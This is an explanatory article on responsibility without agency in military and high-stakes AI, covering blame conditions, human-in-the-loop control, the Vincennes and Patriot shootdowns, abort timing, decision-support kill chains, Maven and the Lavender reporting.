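# Responsibility without agency in military and other high-stakes uses of AI

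## What does responsibility without agency mean?

A person has responsibility without agency when others hold her responsible, or she holds herself responsible, for an outcome she lacked the knowledge, means or freedom to change. The phrase is a description rather than an established technical term. Agency here means the practical ability to affect a decision, which requires knowing what is happening, being able to act in time and being free to refuse. The subject matters in military ethics and law because armed forces use software to find targets and, in some weapons, to attack them, while an operator or officer remains formally in charge. Drivers of partly automated cars, airline pilots and clinicians can be in a similar position.

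In a hypothetical case, a supervisor at a console watches three armed drones. Her commander chose the area and ordered the mission, and she activated the drones. Each drone then searches for military vehicles and attacks anything its software classifies as one, without further approval from her. She has a video feed from each drone and an abort button. When one drone turns towards a truck, she sees what look like civilians in the back. She presses abort, but the command arrives too late and the missile hits the truck. An inquiry later correctly finds that it was her job to stop wrongful attacks and that she did not stop this one, but this does not settle whether she is to blame.

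### Kinds of responsibility

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. Researchers from four British projects on responsibility and autonomous systems published a short declaration on the subject (RAi UK, *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI*). It separates causal, moral, legal, role and virtue responsibility, according to *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, Devitt's chapter on civilian harm in military teams of people and AI. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar division from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and adds tests for applying it.

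Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to acquire, because a person need only be a cause of the outcome, not the most important one. Porter and colleagues suggest asking whether the person's act was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The order, the activation, the wrong classification, the loaded missile and the lack of a timely abort are together sufficient for the strike on the truck, but the other four are not sufficient without the activation. So the supervisor is causally responsible, as are her commander and the engineers. On this account, causal responsibility is necessary for moral blame and legal liability, but not sufficient for either.

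Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a job. The supervisor has a duty to stop wrongful attacks. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable role is the expectation that a human will take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. The supervisor's duty seems similarly unachievable when her link is too slow to stop an attack. Her duties also conflict, because watching one drone closely leaves less attention for the other two. She still has the duty, but its defects are the fault of whoever assigned it.

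A causal link to a harm and a job description are not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. Devitt follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that a person is blameworthy if her actions caused the harm, or were a significant factor in it, and were also faulty. The fault may be intentional, reckless (she foresees the harm and does nothing to prevent it) or negligent (she never considers the probable consequences). The supervisor foresaw the harm and did the one thing the system allowed. On those facts she is not blameworthy, although the inquiry can still reasonably ask her to account for what she saw and when she acted.

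Legal responsibility means liability to a sanction under a particular body of law. The story leaves open whether the supervisor is legally responsible, because a court would need to know which law applied and what it required of someone in her post. Virtue responsibility concerns how trustworthy a person or organisation is. The prompt abort is evidence that the supervisor is trustworthy, but not that the unit is, since it sent out the drones knowing the abort signal might not reach them in time.

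Felt responsibility has to be added to these five, because a person's own sense of responsibility need not match any of them. An inquiry cannot judge how much control a supervisor had by whether she feels guilty. Devitt describes a detached operator who feels too little responsibility and another who takes on more than her part in a large system warrants. Devitt connects the second case with moral injury, the lasting distress of having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that people who act through technology from thousands of miles away may feel less responsible for the results.

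Much unfair blame probably begins when people confuse these meanings. They reason that it was her job to stop the attack and she did not, so it was her fault, without asking whether she could have stopped it.

### The conditions for blame

Philosophers disagree about much of moral responsibility, including free will, but most accounts share three conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, the person must have had some causal influence over the outcome, been able to know and consider the likely consequences, and chosen freely. Devitt's similar conditions for military operators are awareness of the situation, the capability to intervene, and autonomy over the decision. Devitt sometimes uses "agency" for only the last of these, but in the broader sense it includes all three, any of which can fail while the others hold.

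Suppose that the supervisor's abort link is fast and nobody restricts her use of it, but the picture is poor and the software has labelled the truck a rocket launcher. She could stop the attack, and lacks only the knowledge that would give her a reason to. Knowledge can also fail when a person has the right information but stops trusting it. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crews on two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the *Vincennes*' identification because they assumed that its sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information that they lacked.

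Devitt writes that ignorance does not excuse people who kept themselves uninformed. A supervisor who had been looking at her phone, for example, could not plead that she never saw the truck. Philosophers also disagree about how much a person must know to be responsible, and stricter requirements excuse more people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* contrasts the requirement that a person be aware her conduct is wrong, all things considered, with weaker ones, such as a mere capacity to become aware of what makes it wrong.

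In the original story, the supervisor knows what is happening and is free to intervene, but she lacks the capacity to act because nothing she does can reach the drone in time. A slow link is only one way to lose that capacity. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, requires that a person have had the specific competence to perform the action, which an untrained supervisor might lack even with a perfect link.

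Suppose instead that she has a clear picture and a fast link, but has been ordered never to abort without an officer's permission, and the officer refuses. She then doesn't meet the condition of freedom. Devitt holds that people who are coerced or restrained from acting morally cannot be held accountable for the unethical result. This condition is the hardest to judge, because a soldier can usually disobey and accept the consequences, and we attribute autonomy to people in degrees. A milder version of the problem occurs in civilian offices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where software decides on benefits, student loans or tax returns, discretion has moved from the officials whom citizens meet to the managers and computer experts who turn rules into code. Those officials may understand that a decision is wrong but have little opportunity to change it.

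None of these failures makes the supervisor less of a *moral agent*, which Erskine defines as an actor that can deliberate, reflect on its reasons and act on that reflection, and can therefore bear duties and blame. In every version of the story, the supervisor is a moral agent and the drone is not. Erskine regards present AI systems as tools of the people and states that use them. Porter and colleagues also exclude these systems from moral responsibility, because they cannot choose to act otherwise, and from legal responsibility, because no legal system recognises them as persons. Any blame for the truck therefore belongs to a person or an institution.

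### In, on and out of the loop

Military discussions usually describe human control in different terms, by a person's place in the "loop" of decisions leading to an attack. A person *in the loop* must approve each action. A person *on the loop* is a supervisor who watches and can interrupt. A person *out of the loop* has no part once the system is running.

These terms correspond roughly to official American categories. The Pentagon counts a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so the three drones count as autonomous even though somebody is watching them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets,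 that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches semi-autonomous weapons to the human in the loop and operator-supervised autonomous weapons to the human on the loop. It also warns that different groups use competing definitions of "autonomous weapons". In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the Pentagon directive that contains these categories.

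The same machine can fall into different categories depending on the rules for its use. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security reports that in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each attack. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a person in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite such a rule. The Department of Defense instead asks for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

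A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, while the formal decision stays with a person. The officer who approves its recommendations is in the loop by definition, and on paper has more control than the supervisor of the drones. But the loop terms only describe a person's place in a procedure, not whether she understands what is in front of her, has time to act on it, or may say no. The operator of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic sentry gun, must enter a password and then give a manual command before it fires. Erskine points out that these safeguards lose their value if the operator tends to accept the machine's choice of target uncritically.

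### Misplaced blame and missing blame

Whether a person had agency and whether others hold her responsible are independent questions, which gives four combinations.

| | Others hold the person responsible | Others do not hold the person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The person had agency | Fitting responsibility: the commander answers for relying on an abort link he knew to be slow | Evasion: the commander knew about the link and nobody asks him about it |
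| The person lacked agency | Responsibility without agency: the supervisor takes the blame for an attack she could not stop | Excuse: the inquiry clears the supervisor |

The table simplifies agency, which comes in degrees. It also leaves out how people feel, and a supervisor whom everyone excuses may still blame herself. Another important limitation is that it covers only one person and one occurrence at a time.

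*Misplaced responsibility* combines the lower left cell with the upper right. Blame falls on someone with little control while people with more control escape it. Porter and colleagues describe the same pair when they write of overloading some actors with responsibility while others evade it. Erskine uses the term more narrowly, chiefly for the mistake of shifting duties or blame onto machines, which cannot bear them. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which nobody can fittingly be held responsible, because everyone involved belongs in the lower row. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such gaps would grow as people lost direct control over complex computer systems. An inquiry should look higher up when blame is misplaced, but if there is a true gap, it will find no one there to hold responsible.

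One strike can produce both, because it involves several events. Suppose that the drones' software had passed demanding tests and then mistook this truck for a military vehicle for reasons that no engineer, commander or supervisor could have foreseen. There may be a responsibility gap for that mistake. But the commander knew that the link was slow and gave one person three drones to watch, so somebody did have agency over the failure to stop the attack. If the inquiry blames the supervisor for the whole strike, it hides the commander's share and holds the supervisor responsible for an unforeseeable mistake just because they were closest to it. Devitt argues that society is likely to punish operators after an incident because it wants somebody to be accountable.

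Devitt's military example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. Twelve of the sixteen personnel involved received punishments such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining, but no one answered the organisation's question about who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible. The example is less clear-cut than Devitt's use of it suggests. The punishments reached beyond the aircrew to a general officer, and that someone higher up escaped blame does not show that the people below had no control. Kunduz illustrates how an institution can discipline individuals without examining the wider system, but it is weaker evidence that those individuals were blameless.

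### Nissenbaum's barriers and Devitt's apples

People have worried for thirty years that computers would weaken the link between control and blame. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that delegates important tasks to computers. She and her colleagues later revisited these barriers in the context of machine learning (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

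The best known is the problem of *many hands*, in which many people contribute to an outcome and it becomes hard to say who is responsible for it. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part. The investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person, since each person's failing might not have been fatal without the others. Still, several people may each have had some agency and deserve some blame, even if an outsider cannot easily work out the shares, so many hands do not amount to a responsibility gap.

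Nissenbaum's other barriers are excuses that the people and firms behind a system can use. Developers treat *bugs* as unavoidable and so as nobody's fault. People make the *computer a scapegoat*, as if it were a moral actor. The technology industry has *ownership without liability*, owning its software without having to answer for the harm it causes. All of these can leave an accountability gap, where institutions fail in practice to investigate a harm, explain it or impose consequences, even when somebody was plainly at fault.

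In Nissenbaum's account the scapegoat is the machine, but in later work it is often the operator. Madeleine Elish calls operators "moral crumple zones" when they absorb the blame for the failure of a largely automated system. Both can happen in the same case, as when engineers call the misclassification of the truck a bug, the manufacturer points to its contract, and the only question left is why the supervisor did not press abort sooner.

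Devitt, drawing on the political scientist Neta Crawford, observes that militaries tend to attribute civilian deaths to individuals rather than to their own processes. The individuals are either "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to navigate decisions in war. Devitt adds "cooked apples", decent and competent personnel, such as this supervisor, whom the institution places in a decision-making environment where they cannot act well. The label directs attention to the people who built that environment, but it depends on what Devitt acknowledges is a contested premise, that a military organisation can itself bear moral responsibility. Some philosophers deny this because an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame.

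The label also covers two different harms, since Devitt applies it to people who suffer unfair blame, moral injury or both. A supervisor may blame herself for years after an inquiry clears her, or she may receive a reprimand she thinks is unjust and not be troubled by it.

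## Why can a supervisor watch an autonomous weapon err and be unable to stop it?

A person on the loop does not start each attack, so her control depends on interrupting in time. She has to notice that something is wrong, interpret what she sees, decide to stop the attack and press the control, and then the command has to reach the weapon. If this takes longer than the weapon needs to do something irreversible, she cannot prevent the error even if she sees it. Fading attention, unreliable data and extra weapons to watch slow the process. A jammed link, the lack of an abort function or an order not to abort can make stopping the attack impossible.

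### Counting the seconds

The supervisor's margin is the time left minus the time she needs:

margin = time left − (notice + interpret + decide + act + transmit)

The time left runs from the first visible sign of the error to the last moment an abort still works, which may be well before impact. Suppose the supervisor of three drones now has a better link than before. The numbers here are illustrative. When a drone turns towards the truck, an abort will work for another 20 seconds. She needs 4 seconds to notice the turn, 6 to interpret the picture, 3 to decide and 1 to press the button, and the signal takes 2 seconds to arrive. That takes 16 seconds in total, so she stops the attack with 4 seconds to spare.

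Now suppose two drones turn towards different trucks at the same moment. The supervisor notices both alarms within 4 seconds, but she can only examine one picture at a time.

| Seconds after the alarms | First drone | Second drone |
|---|---|---|
| She starts to interpret the picture | 4 | 14 |
| She presses abort | 14 | 24 |
| The abort reaches the drone | 16 | 26 |
| An abort stops working | 20 | 20 |

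The second abort arrives 6 seconds late, although she made no mistake and wasted no time. She also had to choose which drone to look at first before she could know which truck had civilians in it. With *n* simultaneous alarms, the last abort arrives after 4 + 10*n* + 2 seconds, or 36 seconds if all three drones go wrong together. A unit that tested her only on single alarms would conclude that she had enough time.

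Even with one alarm, an average margin of 4 seconds is not safe. If the picture is blurred and the supervisor takes 11 seconds to interpret it instead of 6, she is too late to stop the weapon.

In December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy fighter from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and narrowly missed another. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for suspected friendly fire, but according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), by the time commanders saw the disaster coming, it was too late to make that call. The ship's crew fired these missiles, but anyone trying to call off an attack, including one by an autonomous weapon, can run out of time in the same way.

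Supervisors sometimes have little time to intervene because the threat is fast, not because the weapon was carelessly designed. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile, and a defending crew has to detect, classify and hit it within that time. If the defence waits for a person at every step, the missile may get through.

### Attention that fades

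The 4 seconds for noticing apply only if the supervisor is paying attention. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a weapon that rarely errs is a similar task.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and other air-defence systems for more than 35 years. An Army general once asked his laboratory how to get crews to be vigilant at the right time, and described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) answers that it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from people who monitor automated systems.

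Separately, he describes how operators with little to do lose touch with the situation. They are slower to notice when something goes wrong and slower to take back control, and over time they lose the skills they would need. In the example, if noticing takes 9 seconds instead of 4, the abort arrives one second too late. Hawley's study of Patriot crews drew on inquiry documents, interviews and observation of training, so it doesn't provide real figures for this calculation. But it suggests using the reaction times of someone who has been watching a quiet screen for hours, rather than those of someone expecting a test.

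### Data the crew could not check

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an older system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where there are also friendly aircraft and misidentification is more likely.

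In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They sent an identification signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Believing they were defending themselves, they fired and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

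A minute was long enough to press a button, but the crew had very little to check the symbol against:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit showed no warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
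- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and did not have the wider picture of the airspace.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew therefore had some control, but they believed a missile was coming at them and acted as they had been trained to. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators at US Central Command found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, so the case involves more than a failure to interrupt. It is still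 relevant because a supervisor with the same symbol and the same missing information would have had no better reason to abort than the crew had to wait.

Trusting the system was more dangerous than it looked because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a period with some 41,000 coalition flights. If a hypothetical system recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would produce about ten false alarms and nine true ones. More than half of its alarms would be wrong, even though it identified almost every aircraft correctly. A crew that knew only its overall accuracy would not know how often its alarms were wrong.

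Some people in the Army and its contractors had reason to know that Patriot misclassified targets. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had revealed the problem. Developers did not fully fix it, and operator training did not include the warnings about it. The Army's inquiry criticised that training for its emphasis on "rote drills". According to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also focused on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

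This matters for blame because the crews did not choose what their instructors left out. The people who had the test results and kept teaching crews to trust the system had more control over the error than the crew in the battery did. The training had a rationale, though. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, and no Iraqi ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But the system was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

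### Correct data and a wrong reading

A person who makes the decision with good data can still make a mistake. The captain of the *Vincennes* gave the order to fire on Iran Air Flight 655, an Iranian airliner, even though the ship's Aegis system had collected accurate sensor data. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains an inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments by two senior officers who reviewed it.

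The airliner took off from an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. A crew member on the *Vincennes* picked up an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may have come from another aircraft near the airfield, because his equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it moved away. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. Another crew member then reported several times that it was descending towards the ship, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts who examined the case suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person already convinced of a threat may reject information that does not fit.

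The officer advising the captain on air defence passed on the reports without checking them. A quick look at his own display would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, but General George Crist, the first reviewer, estimated that the captain really had less than one minute to decide.

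The reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report alone would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered warnings, and could have attacked from its true altitude. Crowe also pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Accurate height and speed data could have weakened the case for firing, but could not have shown the captain that this was an airliner. Both reviews call for some caution, since the American military was judging its own officers and the investigators lacked evidence that only Iran could provide.

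Crist gave the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for not checking what he told the captain. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no one in the Navy was to face disciplinary action. Crist's criticism is partly fair, because the adviser, unlike those who shot down the Tornado, had the correct information available to him. But he had only seconds, and he was relying on colleagues he had worked with and trusted. More human control would not have helped unless the crew also had a display that made the climb obvious and a routine for checking alarming reports.

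### Too many things to watch

As the airliner approached, the captain of the *Vincennes* was in a high-speed gun battle with at least two groups of Iranian boats, and one of his ship's guns had jammed. He was also tracking an Iranian patrol aircraft and a helicopter that had come under fire, and he had taken tactical command of two other American ships. He considered the boats the most immediate threat and kept his main display on them, so he relied on other people for information about aircraft.

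His situation resembles the example with two alarms, except that the competing demands were of different kinds. A supervisor of autonomous weapons can face the same problem even if all her weapons are identical. Whether she can cope depends less on how many she supervises than on how often several need her at once. Three drones that each raise an alarm once a day, at different times, may be easy to supervise. But if all three run the same software and meet the same unfamiliar type of truck in a convoy, they may all make the same mistake within seconds. A planner who treats their errors as independent will badly underestimate how often this happens.

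### When the link fails

If the radio link fails, an abort command cannot reach the weapon, however quickly the supervisor sends it. The weapon then follows instructions it was given earlier, which may be to return, circle until the link comes back, or continue the attack. The designers and commanders who chose those instructions had more influence over the outcome than the supervisor.

Poor communications can also deprive a person of the information that would give them a reason to intervene, as in the Tornado case. The Defense Science Board found this to be a general weakness of American air defences in 2003. Systems did not share and match their data as people assumed, and a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

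In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals, so operators routinely lose the link to their drones. One response is terminal guidance, in which an operator picks a target on the video feed and software on the drone steers the last part of the flight, even without a signal. Another is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect.

A person still chooses the target of a drone with terminal guidance, so the drone is semi-autonomous by the American definition. But if the link is lost and a civilian walks into the drone's path, the operator cannot call off the attack. An artillery crew can't call back a shell either, but they know that firing is their last decision. A drone operator may expect to keep control until impact and lose it whenever the enemy's jamming takes effect. An inquiry would therefore need to establish what the operator knew when she chose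 the target, and whether anyone had told her that she might be unable to stop the attack.

It's harder to know how often drones go further and choose their own targets. Manufacturers advertise autonomous targeting, but that doesn't show that a unit used it in a particular attack, or that it worked. Anduril, for example, has given conflicting descriptions of the operator's role with its Altius drone. Anews notes in its account of the 2026 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that armed forces are building more autonomous functions into their systems, but that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. Claims about fully autonomous strikes in Ukraine therefore need evidence from the specific strike, such as recorded data or operator testimony.

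### An abort function that people can use

Even with enough time, a clear picture of the situation and a good communications link, a supervisor needs controls that do what she expects. The second Patriot shootdown of an allied aircraft shows what can happen when they don't.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a chance to check targets before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could track targets without shooting. On 2 April 2003 it showed an incoming ballistic missile. The track was false, and investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once a launcher was ready. With no ballistic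 missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

Central Command's account was somewhat different: according to a summary of its findings reproduced in the AI Incident Database, two Patriot batteries mistook the jet itself for a missile. If so, the crews were looking at a real aircraft with a false label, whereas on Hawley's account the track was false and nothing in it would have helped them recognise the jet.

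A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence after the launch to do this, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias. Who is right depends on what the director could see in the seconds after launch, which is hard to judge because the inquiry reports are classified. But the director had not intended to fire. He either did not know or did not remember what his order would do, so he had to realise that an attack had started before he could think of stopping it. The commanders who had relied on the standby setting to prevent firing also shared in the failure, because taking the system out of standby fired the weapon.

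### Permission to stop

If a supervisor needs an officer's permission to abort, waiting for it can make her too late to stop the weapon, even when he agrees. Suppose he takes 10 seconds to answer. In the example with one alarm, her abort then arrives after 26 seconds instead of 16, and the permission is already useless when she gets it.

After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific approval before firing, even in self-defence. This made another mistaken attack less likely, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get approval when a ballistic missile is coming. A commander might similarly restrict aborts because a supervisor who wrongly calls off an interceptor leaves other people unprotected. Anyone who imposes such a restriction should account for the delay it causes and accept responsibility for what the supervisor can no longer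 prevent.

Formal permission is not much use either if nobody feels able to contradict the prevailing view. On the *Vincennes*, one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre disputed that it was an F-14. A senior officer told reporters that the causes of the *Gettysburg* shootdown included "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

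People may feel responsible even when none of their options would have worked. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Ten seconds after each alarm, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a support system had blocked all but four, two or one of the actions. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two or more, although neither group could have prevented the final crash. These were volunteers in a simulation with nobody's life at stake, so the result may not carry over to soldiers. But it suggests that giving an operator several useless options could make her feel more responsible without giving her any more control.

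## Does approving each target give a person control over the strike?

Suppose an officer is the person in the loop and must approve or reject each target that a decision-support system recommends. Her approval gives her control over a strike only if she can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, has time to do it and is free to say no. Unlike the drone supervisor, she does not have to stop an attack already under way, because none starts until she approves it. But by the time she decides, other people and the software they configured have largely settled what she will see about the target, and often how long she may look at it.

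### From data to approval

Armed forces use the term *kill chain* for the sequence from first information to the launch of a weapon. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, follows a simplified kill chain through a fictional attack. Airwars based the story on kinds of software that it says militaries use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

In the story, software that compares satellite images flags a disused community centre because unmarked trucks are coming and going. The army starts tracking every phone that enters the site. One phone sends a text message, and software translates part of it as "launching soon". Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another program scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army, and the army classifies anyone who scores seven or above as a member. Christo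 scores seven. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. She doesn't speak the dialect of the message, and the duty translator is unavailable. She skips some of the file and confirms the score, and her commanders quickly sign off.

| Step | What happens to Christo | What others settled before the analyst looked |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The army collects phone, social media and camera records | Which records to collect, and how accurate they are |
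| Detection | Software flags the site, then the phone | What counts as unusual activity, and where the tracked area ends |
| Nomination | A score of seven makes him a suspected enemy | What goes into the score, and the threshold of seven |
| Ranking | The words "launching soon" make his case urgent | Which words trigger the emergency procedure |
| Review | The analyst reads part of his file | The time limit, the translation and the choice of evidence |
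| Approval | Commanders accept her conclusion | The form in which the case reaches them |

If the army had set the threshold at eight, Christo would not be on the list, although nothing about him would be different. Whoever set it at seven probably had more influence over his fate than the analyst did. According to his file, about 30% of his Facebook contacts are enemy soldiers, he called soldiers six times in two weeks, and cameras recorded him near a base three times. All of this could also be true of a civilian whose brother is in the army. Someone who knew the family could tell the analyst if this were the case, but she can't learn it from the file.

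The sequence is different for a building that planners chose long before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, draws on interviews with former military leaders to describe the American procedure for such "deliberate" targets. Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of them compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers check the targets again in the last day or two before a strike, and if they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail.

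Much of this work is now done with the Maven Smart System, a program made by the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources on one screen, suggests targets, helps staff rank them and recommends weapons. It also includes Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, but accounts of what Claude does there conflict. Albergotti reports that it scans and summarises documents and is far from able to make targeting decisions. Military Times reports that it ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Even if Claude only summarises documents, its summaries affect the decisions of an officer who has no time to read anything else.

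Maven can also misidentify what is in a picture. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, it identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. These figures are more relevant to a truck on a video feed than to a building already on a target list.

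### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That pace does not prove that nobody could have checked the targets properly, because reviewers could have worked in parallel. A single reviewer taking 1,000 targets one after another would have had about 86 seconds for each, but 20 teams, to pick an illustrative number, working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes. Review also began before the first strike. The New Indian Express (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the war, describes officials assessing and approving more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days. If that took three days, the same 20 teams would have had about 86 minutes for each.

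Extra teams don't help with a step that only one person may perform. If a single commander had to approve all 1,000 targets in 24 hours, she would again have 86 seconds for each, without sleep. She could not repeat the teams' work in that time, so she would mostly be relying on their judgment.

The quality of the review matters as much as its length. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that reviewers catch 30% of the wrong ones. If they reject those 30 and no correct recommendations, they approve 970 targets, of which 70, or about 7%, are wrong, compared with 10% before the review.

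Reviewing the list again can catch more errors. If a list starts with 100 errors and each review independently catches 30% of those that remain, 100 × 0.7ⁿ are left after *n* reviews. But reviewers who consult the same database are not independent. Suppose that 40 of the 100 errors come from false entries in a database that every reviewer trusts. No review can then catch those 40, though each still catches 30% of the others.

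| Number of reviews | Errors left if reviews are independent | Errors left if 40 come from the shared database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 82 |
| 2 | 49 | 69 |
| 3 | 34 | 61 |
| 5 | 17 | 50 |

In the last column, the number of errors never falls below 40, however many people sign the form. Earlier signatures provide no evidence about those 40 targets, though an officer who sees five signatures may reasonably feel reassured.

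Faster software can also increase the number of wrong strikes without making any recommendation worse. At the same rates, a slower staff that produced only 100 recommendations would let 7 errors through instead of 70.

### Lavender

The best-known claims about hurried approval come from *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine published in April 2024. Lavender is a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war, and that the army let officers adopt its lists without thoroughly checking why it had marked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence.

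One officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp". He said staff would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. According to the article, they did this even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The sources also said that the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior operative, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

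If the 10% rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. Being marked was only the first step, so this doesn't show how many people the army approved or attacked. At 20 seconds each, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Ten minutes each would take 30 times as long, so a short check could save a lot of labour for an army that wanted targets quickly. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said that "they were always pressuring us" to provide more targets, so some staff may have had little freedom to slow down.

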